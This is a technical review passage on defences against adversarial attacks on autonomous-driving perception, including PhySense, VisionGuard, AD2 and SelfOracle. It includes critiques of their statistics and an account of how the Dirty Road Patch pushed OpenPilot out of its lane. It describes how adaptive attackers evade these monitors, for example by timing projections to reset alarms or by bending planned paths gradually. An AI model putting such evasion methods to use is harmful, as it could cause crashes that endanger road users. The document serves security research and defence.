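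The third attack is possible because PhySense saves time by keeping an object's label from frame to frame once its own label has matched the detector's. Parts of PhySense are not differentiable, so the attackers used a genetic algorithm, which tries many candidate patterns and recombines the best. The search is slow, and Yu and colleagues say that the second attack could do better with unlimited time. The table is therefore best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve.

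The first attack also left out size, the most important evidence. When the researchers retrained PhySense without one kind of evidence at a time, the share of labels it corrected fell from 98.3% to 88.6% without relations, 87.0% without texture, 83.3% without behaviour and 70.2% without size. An attacker who could distort the estimated 3D box would change the size, and probably the behaviour and relations too, since PhySense derives all three from that box.

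### A retest and a faster design

*Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), which retested PercepGuard, also retested PhySense and got weaker results than Yu and colleagues had. On nuScenes with large printed-style patches, PhySense detected 91.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 8.8% of benign samples. With small projected patterns, it detected 81.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14.5% of benign samples. The study's own defence, which compares an object's appearance with its trajectory, detected 85.5% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 7.5% of benign samples.

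The new defence is also faster because it reuses features that the object detector has already computed. It added 0.015 to 0.019 seconds per frame, compared with 0.028 to 0.043 for PhySense on the same hardware.

Reusing the detector's features makes the defence harder to move to another vehicle. The researchers trained it with YOLOv8, then attached it to a different detector, Faster R-CNN, without retraining. On BDD100K with medium patches, the detection rate fell from 93.6% to 84.2% and the false alarm rate rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. The share of missed attacks and the false alarm rate both more than doubled, though the researchers call the change small.

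Two other adaptive attacks lowered detection less than the one that cut it to 76.1%. Smoothing the movement of the boxes reduced detection from 93.5% to 80.5%, and suppressing their rapid shaking reduced it to 78.4%.

### Motion measured by a different sensor

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) applies PercepGuard's idea to harbour defence, where an uncrewed attack boat may be disguised as a fishing or pleasure boat. A shore camera assigns the class, and radar measures the motion. If the boat's motion is unusual for that class, the check raises an alarm.

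Reifschneider points out that PercepGuard gets its motion from the camera, so an attack on the camera can corrupt both the motion and the class it is compared with. With radar, changing a boat's appearance doesn't change its measured motion. The attacker has to make the boat move like the class it imitates, which usually means approaching more slowly or less directly, giving defenders more time.

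In simulation, the check caught nearly all fast, direct approaches by boats disguised as pleasure craft, but it missed some slower or indirect ones. Simple limits on motion worked better than fitted statistical models. The limits worked almost as well when they were the same for every class, so the camera's label contributed less than one would expect in a check of whether class and motion agree.

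The check flagged 4.9% of benign encounters overall and 12.3% of those with pleasure craft, which move in more varied ways. Driving could have a similar problem with cyclists, whose normal movements overlap with those of both pedestrians and cars. The study added simulated attacks to recorded ship-transponder tracks, which stood in for radar. It also assumed that the system always matches each radar track to the right boat in the camera image, which is difficult in crowded water.

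### Whether the extra models are independent

An extra model helps most when it fails in different cases from the detector, which often seems to happen when attackers don't know about the extra model. VOGUES detected all four digital attacks at the same rate because noise computed against the detector or tracker did not disturb the pose estimator.

An adaptive attacker can target all of the models with the same pattern, so the models are not independent. Each additional network still makes the attack harder, and in VOGUES the attacker had to change the image much more. But a large printed or projected pattern can already change pixels by that much.

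Muller and colleagues support their design with a theorem from KEMLP, an earlier defence that combines a main model with several auxiliary ones. The theorem guarantees an improvement if

γ > √(4/(n + 1) × ln(1/(1 − α)))

where α is the main model's accuracy, n is the number of auxiliary models, and γ combines the accuracy of all of them. For a detector that is right 90% of the time and two auxiliary models, γ would have to exceed 1.75, but by its definition it can't exceed 0.83. The theorem therefore gives VOGUES no guarantee, though it could apply to a system with many more models.

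The models can also share inputs. In the 2026 appearance-trajectory defence, the visual features and the boxes both come from the detector under attack. PhySense uses a separate network for its 3D boxes, but most of its evidence depends on that one network. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on the sensor readings could corrupt their physical evidence. Darkness or a blocked view can degrade all the models that use the camera at the same time, even without an attack.

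A measurement from another sensor is stronger evidence, as Man and colleagues found when they gave PercepGuard the vehicle's speed. Radar and lidar can provide this kind of evidence about an object's distance and speed if the system matches their readings to the right object.

Extra models also add false alarms. If a system raises an alarm whenever either of two checks does, and each wrongly flags 2% of tracks, the combined false alarm rate is 2% when their errors always coincide, 4% when they never do, and 3.96% when they are independent. Independence makes a second check useful against attacks, but it also nearly doubles the false alarms. PhySense avoids some of this by adding up its evidence before deciding, but then strong false evidence of one kind can outweigh weak true evidence of another.

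## VisionGuard: watching the vehicle's own motion

*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the vehicle is moving smoothly, using only sensors that measure its own movement, not images, boxes or labels. A patch that works in some frames and fails in others can make the vehicle brake, release the brakes and brake again, so a forecast based on its recent motion will repeatedly be wrong.

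An unrelated detector, also called VisionGuard (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020), compresses a single image and flags it if the classifier's output changes significantly.

### From motion sensors to an alarm

VisionGuard's forecasts come from an ARIMA model (autoregressive integrated moving average), a standard statistical tool for predicting a series of values from its own past:

forecast(t) = μ + Σᵢ φᵢ × s(t−i) + Σᵢ θᵢ × e(t−i)

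Here s(t−i) are past values, e(t−i) are past forecast errors, and training determines the constant μ and the weights φ and θ. "Integrated" means the model can work with the changes between values instead of the values themselves. Han and colleagues trained the model on 100 simulated drives in which the vehicle speeds up gradually, holds its speed, steers, and brakes evenly to a stop.

The check has five steps:

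1. A Kalman filter combines satellite positions, which arrive 12.5 times a second, with readings from an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation 100 times a second. The result is a corrected estimate of the vehicle's position, heading and speed.
2. The ARIMA model makes two forecasts. The short-term forecast uses five past values spread over the last 25 frames and predicts one frame ahead. The long-term forecast uses the last five frames and predicts the next five.
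3. VisionGuard computes a residual for each forecast, which is its distance from the corrected estimate.
4. If the short-term residual exceeds 0.2 and the long-term residual exceeds 0.4, VisionGuard enters a warning state for 50 frames. (The paper gives these thresholds without units.)
5. During the warning, it adds up both residuals frame by frame. If the sum exceeds a threshold, 10 in most of the simulated tests, it raises an alarm, and the vehicle ignores further driving commands and slows to a stop. Otherwise the sum returns to zero when the warning ends.

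The accumulated sum matters because normal braking also triggers the warning. In one benign test, the warning began at frame 25, when the vehicle reacted to a real stop sign. A simplified forecaster shows why the sum can still separate normal braking from an attack. Suppose it assumes that the speed will change by as much in the next half-second as it did in the last one. A vehicle driving at 12 m/s then brakes at 3 m/s², either steadily or in every other half-second:

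| Half-second | Steady braking: speed (m/s) | Forecast error | Braking on and off: speed (m/s) | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | | 1.5 | | 9.0 |

Because VisionGuard uses only the vehicle's response, the same check applies to hiding, appearing and misclassification attacks. It also doesn't need other objects in the scene for comparison, and it takes only one to three milliseconds per frame.

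VisionGuard can detect an attack only if the attack makes the vehicle move unevenly. It would miss a patch that hides a sign in every frame, because the vehicle keeps driving at constant speed. A tracker can also remove the uneven motion by bridging brief misses, so that the vehicle brakes evenly, but in that case the attack has failed too. In Han and colleagues' simulations, the perception results went straight to the simulator's control interface, so flicker probably disturbed the vehicle more than it would in a system with a tracker.

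### The claim that no patch works in every frame

VisionGuard depends on stationary patches being unreliable, an idea that predates the system. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reported that a car approaching an altered stop sign would classify it correctly in most frames, and concluded that the car would make the right decision most of the time.

Han and colleagues reviewed the demonstration videos from earlier attack studies and found interruptions in nearly all the footage they could assess, although they had no such data for about half of the methods they listed. They also argue that attackers optimise for the wrong sign sizes. Many attacks treat all sizes in the image as equally likely, but when Han and colleagues drove towards a stop sign from 50 metres away, the sign was small in most of the 1,470 frames. Attackers can fix this weakness. Wang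 and colleagues had already identified it in their 2023 study and used the correct distribution of sizes to build stronger attacks.

The paper's theoretical argument is a theorem. Let p be the chance that the detector still recognises the patched sign in a frame, N the number of frames, d the width of the image in pixels, and d₀ the sign's width when the detector first finds it. The chance P of fooling the detector in every frame then satisfies

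P ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ, with n = (2N/d) × (⌊ln(d₀/d) / ln((1 − p)/(2 − 3p))⌋ + 1)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Because n grows with N, the limit falls exponentially as the number of frames rises. Han and colleagues conclude that the chance of fooling all 70 frames in their example is "extremely small".

The formula doesn't support that conclusion. With 70 frames, an image 416 pixels wide and a sign that is 30 pixels wide at first, n is between 1.3 and 2.0 for the values of p below:

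| Chance that the detector finds the sign in a frame (p) | Theorem's limit on fooling all 70 frames | Chance if the 70 frames were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% |
| 10% | 84% | 0.06% |
| 30% | 49% | 1 in 70 billion |

Under the theorem, a patch that fails in a tenth of frames could therefore fool the detector throughout the approach up to 84% of the time. At 10 frames per second, the approach would have to last about three minutes for this upper bound to fall below 1%.

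Even this weak limit depends on frames being independent. The proof multiplies the patch's chances of success in single frames, but its successes and failures come in clusters. Suppose a patch works in every frame on 90% of approaches and in no frame on the rest, perhaps because of the light. Its success rate per frame is 90%, and so is its chance of working throughout an approach.

The proof also treats a distant patch as a weaker perturbation, which implies that attacks become less effective with distance. But one sticker attack in Wang and colleagues' 2024 study was more effective from farther away, fooling YOLO v3 in 99.2% of frames at 15 to 20 metres and 56.6% at 5 to 10 metres.

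A more recent paper, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), measured how long failures last. Fernandez and colleagues put adversarial patches on a simulated bus shelter and a roadside billboard and tested three driving systems built on vision-language models, taking 8 to 12 frames from each approach, half a second apart. The patches caused the unsafe action in about 75% of frames, and the longest unbroken run of failures averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, which is three seconds or more. If frames were independent, a 75% success rate would give a longest run of about five frames in a ten-frame sequence. After allowing for the correlation between frames in their statistics, they conclude that defences that wait for three to five frames to agree would fail.

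### Attacks that don't need every frame

Even if no patch could work in every frame, that would protect the vehicle only if an attack needed every frame. A hiding attack on a stop sign needs only the frames before the braking distance, as Wang and colleagues' 2023 study shows for a sticker attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph, where that distance is about 20 metres:

| Distance to the sign | Original sticker: frames fooled | Redesigned sticker: frames fooled |
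|---|---|---|
| 30–35 m | 96.1% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 15–20 m | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 4.3% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated runs in which the car ran the sign | 0% | 100% |

The redesigned sticker fails almost completely within 15 metres, but the car still ran the sign in all ten trials. Han and colleagues did not test VisionGuard against this attack. The car would probably drive at constant speed and then brake hard once, as a careful driver would on seeing a sign that a truck had been hiding. This matches the steady braking case in the simplified example above, which has a sum of 1.5.

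Han and colleagues' premise fits somewhat better for cars that store each sign they detect, because one detection defeats a hiding attack. In 2024, Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of storing signs by multiplying an attack's success rates over successive stretches of road, each as long as the distance the car covers while it stores a sign. One attack fooled YOLO v3 in 87.1% of frames on average, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 45.1%. For a weaker attack on YOLO v2, the two figures were 56.8% and 6.6%. This calculation also treats the chances as independent, but it multiplies them over a few stretches of road instead of dozens of frames.

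Storing detected signs doesn't help VisionGuard itself, though. After a single detection, the car keeps the sign in memory and brakes evenly, whatever the detector does next. It also stops smoothly for a false sign.

A changing viewpoint, which Han and colleagues expected to break an attack, can even help the attacker. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a fixed vehicle camouflage whose pattern looks different from each angle. As another car approaches, the camouflaged vehicle's detected position shifts a little further in each frame, so the error is consistent over time. The approaching car's software infers that the vehicle is cutting in and brakes hard. The attack succeeded in up to 87.5% of cases on recorded driving scenes.

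### Detection in simulation

Han and colleagues ran their main tests in the simulators LGSVL and CARLA, at 10 frames per second. They report that VisionGuard detected every attack. The paper counts nine attacks, but the table of results lists seven settings based on six methods:

| Attack | Effect | Warning (frame) | Alarm (frame) | Accumulated residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAP | Hides a stop sign | 35 | 65 | 16.8 |
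| RP2 | Changes a stop sign's class | 40 | 65 | 17.3 |
| ShapeShifter | Changes a stop sign's class | 35 | 65 | 15.2 |
| ShapeShifter | Hides a stop sign | 25 | 50 | 17.1 |
| AdvCam | Changes a stop sign's class | 45 | 50 | 11.9 |
| Nested-AE | Creates a false stop sign | 25 | 35 | 15.5 |
| Adv-MSF | Hides a bench from camera and lidar | 35 | 60 | 14.6 |

The alarm came 0.5 to 3 seconds after the warning, and at 30 mph a vehicle covers 40 metres in three seconds. The frame numbers start at the beginning of the run, so they don't show how long the attack had been affecting the vehicle.

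The researchers then varied the scene for SLAP, RP2 and ShapeShifter. They turned the sign by 30 degrees, added a person and another vehicle, changed the light, added rain or fog, damaged and wetted the road, raised the starting speed, and switched to a different map. VisionGuard again detected every attack, with alarms between frames 35 and 65. The number of runs behind these results is unclear because the paper gives 36 runs in total in one place, ten runs per attack in another, and 90 evaluation scenarios in a third.

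The paper also compares VisionGuard with PercepGuard and with DetectorGuard, which has a mathematical guarantee against some patches. It tests each defence on 45 runs with SLAP and 45 with ShapeShifter, which here made the detector read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

| Defence | SLAP detected | ShapeShifter detected |
|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | 71.1% | 0% |
| PercepGuard | 0% | 100% |
| VisionGuard | 100% | 100% |

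PercepGuard's 0% against a hiding attack is expected. Its 100% is surprising, because stop signs and speed limit signs move alike. The scoring may explain this result, since a run of 100 frames counted as detected if even one frame was flagged. A check that flagged 3% of frames at random would "detect" 95% of runs. The comparison includes no false alarm rates for any of the three defences, so it can't rule this out.

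Other researchers can repeat only part of this work. The code release for *VisionGuard* (2024) contains saved data only for SLAP. According to its notes, nobody can collect the data again in the same way because the developers of the LGSVL simulator have stopped maintaining it.

### The small ground vehicle

For a physical test, Han and colleagues drove a small uncrewed vehicle along a closed campus road towards printed stop signs. It started 10 metres from each sign at 5 m/s, and its camera ran at 30 frames per second. The vehicle had no satellite receiver, so a detailed map supplied its position. The adversarial signs carried the SLAP pattern, which its inventors had designed for a projector but which Han and colleagues printed in colour. The test had 30 runs:

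| Sign | Position | Accumulated residual | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 m to the left | 1.53 | 0% |
| Ordinary | 1.5 m to the right | 2.74 | 3.3% |
| Adversarial | 1.5 m to the left | 7.13 | 100% |
| Adversarial | 1.5 m to the right | 8.29 | 100% |

The 3.3% false alarm rate is one in 30 runs. The alarms came at frame 40, about 1.3 seconds into the run, when a vehicle that had kept its speed would be just over 3 metres from the sign.

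The attacks' accumulated residuals are all below 10, the alarm threshold in the simulated tests, so the road tests must have used a lower one. The paper doesn't say how the researchers chose it. If they set it after seeing these runs, the clean separation between ordinary and adversarial signs is weaker evidence than it looks.

VisionGuard also detected the attack in all 15 further drives, in which one or two pedestrians walked around in bright or dim light.

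### What twenty runs can establish

The false alarm results come from small samples. To choose the length of the warning window, Han and colleagues ran 20 benign and 20 attacked approaches for each setting, using SLAP:

| Starting speed | Warning window (frames) | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km/h | 80 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 45 km/h | 100 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 45 km/h | 120 | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
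| 90 km/h | 30 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 90 km/h | 50 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 90 km/h | 70 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

If a detector's false alarm rate is r per run, the chance of no false alarms in 20 runs is (1 − r)²⁰. At r = 14% this is still about 5%, so having no false alarms in 20 runs is compatible with a rate of one in seven. Similarly, the ground vehicle's one false alarm in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%, and 20 detections out of 20 are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 86%. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 1% per run would take about 300 benign runs without a false alarm.

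The best window is also twice as long at 45 km/h as at 90 km/h. A real vehicle changes speed as it drives, so it would have to adjust the window, and the tests did not cover this.

Other results in the paper suggest that false alarms are more common than these counts imply. Han and colleagues varied the alarm threshold over 20 benign and 20 attacked runs for each of several attacks and scenes, and report AUC values between 0.86 and 0.93. A threshold that catches every attack must have a false alarm rate of at least 1 − AUC, or 7% to 14% of benign runs for these values. This is hard to reconcile with a 100% detection rate and almost no false alarms.

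Han and colleagues found that, in simulation, heavy rain and dense fog made the detector unstable enough to trigger false alarms, although lighter rain and fog did not. They also tested 30 videos from real roads with three detectors, and one failed because a very bumpy road had blurred the images. VisionGuard can't distinguish these cases from attacks, since in both the vehicle reacts to a detector that keeps changing its output. They suggest removing rain and fog from the images before detection and making the detectors more robust.

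### Attackers outside the tests

VisionGuard's threat model covers stationary patches and objects. Han and colleagues assume that the satellite and inertial sensors are trustworthy, citing existing defences against false satellite signals. They exclude screens and projectors, and concede that an attacker with a projector who knows the length of the warning window could stop projecting until the window ends and then start again, resetting the accumulated sum to zero with each pause.

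Within this scope, VisionGuard's designers did not test an attacker who tries to evade the check. They argue that no known method produces a patch robust enough to work consistently, so their section on adaptive attacks only varies VisionGuard's own settings. An attacker who knew about the check would not need a patch that works everywhere, only one whose failures come in one block, as with the redesigned stop-sign sticker. On simulated drones, the *FlyTrap* attack evaded VisionGuard at every threshold tested.

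## Checks on end-to-end and lane-keeping systems

VisionGuard can raise an alarm only after an attack has begun to disturb the vehicle's motion. Raising an alarm earlier requires evidence from inside the driving system, but end-to-end driving policies and lane-keeping systems may output no object boxes to check. A lane-keeping system detects the lane lines, plans a path between them and steers along it. A check on either kind of system needs a rule for deciding when the camera images, the network's internal features, the planned path or the steering command have changed implausibly.

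### Limits on steering

The simplest rule is a fixed limit on how fast the steering angle can change. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes one in OpenPilot, open-source driver assistance software that owners can install in many ordinary cars. OpenPilot updates its steering 100 times a second, and on the car models in the study, each update could change the steering angle by at most 0.25°, or 25° per second.

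The limit works well against isolated errors. If an attack fools the network in one camera frame and the software commands a 90° steering change, the actual angle can change by only 1.25° before the next frame arrives, which moves a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres.

But the limit has to allow every manoeuvre the car might need, and an attack that stays within it for many frames can do serious damage.

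### Two planned paths, half a second apart

A more sensitive rule compares successive plans. A driving policy usually plans several seconds ahead and replans long before it has driven the whole path, so successive plans overlap in time. If the scene has not changed unexpectedly, they should roughly agree where they overlap.

Suppose a car driving at 10 m/s plans to go straight ahead, with a waypoint every half-second for three seconds. Half a second later it has moved 5 metres and makes a new plan that bends to the left. Each plan starts from the car's position at the time, so the check first converts the new plan to the old coordinates by adding 5 metres to every forward distance. (If the car had turned, the check would also have to rotate the new plan.) Positions below are in metres, forward and to the left:

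| Time since first plan | First plan | New plan | New plan, converted | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5, 0 | – | – | – |
| 1.0 s | 10, 0 | 5, 0.1 | 10, 0.1 | 0.1 m |
| 1.5 s | 15, 0 | 10, 0.3 | 15, 0.3 | 0.3 m |
| 2.0 s | 20, 0 | 15, 0.7 | 20, 0.7 | 0.7 m |
| 2.5 s | 25, 0 | 20, 1.2 | 25, 1.2 | 1.2 m |
| 3.0 s | 30, 0 | 25, 1.8 | 30, 1.8 | 1.8 m |
| 3.5 s | – | 30, 2.6 | 35, 2.6 | – |

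The plans overlap at five waypoints, where they disagree by an average of 0.82 metres. The new plan would move the car 2.6 metres sideways, about 70% of the width of a 3.6-metre highway lane.

Whether 0.82 metres is suspicious depends on how much plans disagree in normal driving. Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, measured this on nuScenes frames half a second apart, with no attacks. They wanted to make planning steadier, and their planner, MomAD, picks the candidate path that lies closest to the previous plan. These are the average disagreements, in metres, for plans that look one, two and three seconds ahead:

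| Planner | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| VAD | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| SparseDrive | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| MomAD | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| SparseDrive, turns only | 0.34 | 0.70 | 1.33 |
| MomAD, turns only | 0.32 | 0.54 | 1.05 |

The plans in the example are about as consistent as an ordinary pair from SparseDrive, so a threshold low enough to flag them would also flag a large share of normal driving. Song and colleagues report only dataset-wide averages, which are not enough to set a threshold because the false alarm rate depends on how often the disagreement is unusually large.

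Steadier planners should allow lower thresholds, and planners are slowly becoming steadier. At six seconds, SparseDrive's plans disagreed by 1.99 metres on average, MomAD's by 1.61 and those of *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) by 1.60. *MomADv2* (2026) reduced MomAD's average disagreement by 6.6%. However, if an attack alters one plan, a planner that prefers paths close to its last one may keep choosing the false path, and its later plans would then agree with each other.

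Researchers have tried to predict when a robot is about to fail at a task by measuring disagreement between its successive action predictions. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) measures the statistical distance between successive predictions, sums it over the run, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set on successful runs. *ActProbe* (2026) uses the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of successive action sequences.

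A third method, from *VLA-FAIL* (2026), divides the difference by the robot's average speed. Robots also change their plans in successful runs, so the method worked well only with heavy smoothing, in which each new score gives 90% weight to the previous one. After a sudden jump, the smoothed score takes 22 steps to get 90% of the way to its new level. That is about one second for a policy that replans 20 times a second, but 11 seconds for one that replans twice a second.

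The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a driving policy's planned path matches the manoeuvre described in the model's text output. It does not check whether successive plans agree.

As of late 2026, researchers do not appear to have tested disagreement between successive plans as an attack alarm on a driving policy. Results would probably be mixed, because a steady false path produces a large disagreement only when it begins, like the steady shift of a car's box in the earlier example. In *ReasonBreak* (2026), successful attacks on the paths planned by vision-language driving models often lasted several consecutive steps.

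### AD2: three cameras and two moments

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) instead built a neural network that detects attacks from the images. It processes six at a time, from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive time steps. They based it on spatial consistency, meaning that overlapping cameras should show the same scene, and temporal consistency, meaning that little should change within a twentieth of a second.

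The detector works in four steps:

1. A small image network compresses each image into 64 numbers.
2. A transformer, a network that weighs every input against every other, compares the three cameras.
3. A second transformer compares the two time steps.
4. A final layer labels the current images as benign or as one of three attacks.

The researchers simulated all three attacks. The first, Poltergeist, uses sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. The second uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the image. The third adds "ghost objects", small pixel changes that make object detectors report things that aren't there.

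They first measured the damage to two driving agents in the CARLA simulator, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a single route of 1,130 metres. The attacks altered only the cameras, while lidar and other sensors stayed accurate. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty that shrinks with every collision or traffic violation. Without attacks, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. These are the scores under the strongest version of each attack, applied to every frame, every 4th frame or every 11th:

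| Attack | Transfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic blur | 0.13 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 26 | 70 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |
| Ghost objects | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |

Similar scores can result from very different driving. Under continuous blur, Transfuser collided 11 times and ran three red lights before it got stuck, while under continuous interference it got stuck after 3 metres without hitting anything. Many of the differences in score are probably noise, since the paper seems to report one run per setting, and Interfuser did better with interference in every 11th frame than with no attack. Even so, brief attacks can matter, since blurring fewer than two frames a second cut Transfuser's score to 36.

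Sahu and colleagues recorded image pairs on one route to train the detector and on another to test it. The test set had 1,780 benign pairs and 890 pairs for each attack. They compared AD2 with simpler detectors, including LAP4, which measures image sharpness; CoP, which flags unusual images without training on attacks; and CyberDet, a network that processes differences computed within an image.

| Detector | Benign images recognised | Blur detected | Ghost objects detected | Interference detected | Overall accuracy |
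|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 0.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40.2% |
| LAP4 | 89.8% | 100% | 0% | 12% | 58.5% |
| CyberDet | 97.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| AD2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CoP's 100% score on interference is uninformative because it also labelled nearly all the benign images as interference. AD2 is also small and fast, with 1.1 million parameters and 0.16 milliseconds per check on a workstation graphics card, compared with 23.5 million and 0.26 milliseconds for CyberDet.

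AD2's perfect score is weak evidence that it would raise few false alarms on the road. It raised none in 1,780 benign pairs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of 0.17% per frame, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second. The pairs also come from one simulated route, so they cover few of the conditions a car meets.

There is also good reason to doubt that AD2 detects temporal inconsistency at all. Its dataset includes pairs in which only the first frame is attacked, which count as benign, and pairs in which only the second is, which count as attacks, and both show the same kind of abrupt change. In other pairs, both frames are attacked. To label all of these correctly, the network has to recognise what an attacked image looks like, because a change between frames does not show whether a pair counts as an attack. CyberDet's 98% also suggests that a single image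 is usually enough. The researchers did not test a version without the temporal transformer, so its contribution is unknown.

Sahu and colleagues trained AD2 on the same three attacks they tested it on, so the results don't show whether it would detect a new one. They acknowledge that their attackers did not know about the detector, and leave adaptive attacks to future work. They argue that such attacks would be difficult because they would need very precise sound or radio patterns. This is a fair point about blur and interference, but a printed patch needs no sound or radio signal, and they did not test one.

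Another untested case is a delayed camera. In *STA* (2026), an attacker replaces a sensor's current reading with one from a moment earlier that is valid on its own. If the attacker delayed all three cameras by the same amount, AD2 would receive a normal pair of images and have no basis for an alarm. Only a comparison with another sensor, such as lidar or the speedometer, could reveal the delay.

### SelfOracle: learning what normal driving looks like

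An older approach does not train on attacks. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) built SelfOracle to warn that a self-driving car was about to crash or leave the road because of unfamiliar conditions. They trained autoencoders to reconstruct images of normal driving. The error for a frame is the mean squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels.

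SelfOracle averages the errors of the last k frames and compares the average with a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution (a standard curve for positive, skewed quantities) to the errors from normal driving and picked the value that those errors should exceed only 5% or 1% of the time.

They tested SelfOracle in the Udacity driving simulator with three driving networks on three tracks, at up to 30 mph. During the drives they gradually added darkness, rain, snow or fog. The best-performing autoencoder gave these results, with false alarms counted per window of about three seconds:

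| Intended false alarm rate | Crashes and road departures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, added weather or darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

If the windows were back to back, a false alarm rate of 4.6% would mean about 55 false alarms an hour, and 0.2% would mean two or three. The paper's summary pairs the 77% with a 1% false alarm rate, but the two figures come from different thresholds.

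The warnings came up to six seconds before the car failed. At 30 mph, a car covers 80 metres in that time. The researchers advise caution because they added the bad weather gradually, so the images were already unusual long before the failure. An attack that begins suddenly would not give this early warning.

They also tried a version that predicts each frame from the preceding ones instead of rebuilding it. It ranked dangerous windows above normal ones almost as well as the best autoencoder did, but at the 5% threshold it predicted only 10% of the failures.

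SelfOracle's tests included no attacks. Like Mao and colleagues, it averages error over the whole image, so it has the same weakness against small patches. Their later design also shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels, which would reduce a 60-pixel patch in a high-definition frame to about 2 by 4 pixels.

A learned model can also predict the network's internal features instead of the image. In *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026), the prediction error of a small world model detected every isolated false frame in a simulated block-moving task. When the attacker altered all the frames to show one consistent false scene, the error detected only 42% to 59% of the clips at a 5% false alarm rate.

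### The Dirty Road Patch

Sato and colleagues attacked lane keeping with a road patch that looks like a dirty repair. Because of the steering limit, fooling one frame moves the car by only a fraction of a millimetre, so the attack had to work in many frames in a row. Each camera image also depends on how far the patch has already pushed the car sideways.

They solved this by simulating the drift while computing the patch:

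1. They started from a recording of an ordinary drive along the road and converted each frame to an overhead view.
2. They pasted the patch into the first frame and ran OpenPilot's lane keeping to get a steering decision.
3. A motion model, a set of equations for how a car responds to steering, gave the car's new position.
4. They shifted and rotated the next recorded frame to match that position, and repeated the process to the end of the clip.
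5. They adjusted the patch to bend OpenPilot's planned path as much as possible over all the frames together, while penalising bright, conspicuous patterns.

They tested the attack in 80 scenarios based on real driving recordings and counted it as a success if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver needs to react. That takes a sideways shift of 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road. The attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of scenarios, after 0.9 seconds on average. For comparison, they also optimised a patch for random positions and angles within a single frame:

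| Length of patch | Dirty Road Patch | Patch optimised on a single frame |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% |

A limit on sudden steering can't stop this attack, because it restricts each step separately and the drift adds up over many steps. If the steering angle keeps growing at a constant rate, the sideways shift grows roughly with the cube of time. If the shift is at most 0.3 millimetres after the first frame, it is at most about 0.3 × n³ millimetres after n frames. That is 0.3 metres after 10 frames and 0.8 metres after 14 frames, or 0.7 seconds at 20 frames per second.

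A stricter limit would help little. At a tenth of the steering rate, the car could still leave a highway lane in about 1.5 seconds. To keep it in the lane for 2.5 seconds, the limit would have to be about 50 times lower than the original, or 0.5° per second, and the car could not then follow ordinary bends.

Comparing successive plans might do better, at least when the patch first takes effect. In a test with a printed road and patch at 1:12 scale, OpenPilot's steering decision was 24.5° left with the patch and 0.9° right without it. A change that large between one plan and the next could be big enough to notice. Sato and colleagues optimised the patch to move the car quickly, without trying to hide the bend from a check. An attacker who knew about the check could bend the path a little more in each frame and, as the steering figures show, still have time to push the car out of its lane.

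The car's existing safety features did not prevent crashes when the researchers tested the attack. They installed OpenPilot in a Toyota Camry and fed a recorded attack into its lane detection at 28 mph, with cardboard boxes beside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs. The lane departure warning never sounded because it relies on the same lane detection that the attack had corrupted. The automatic emergency braking did not activate, and the collision warning sounded in only five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

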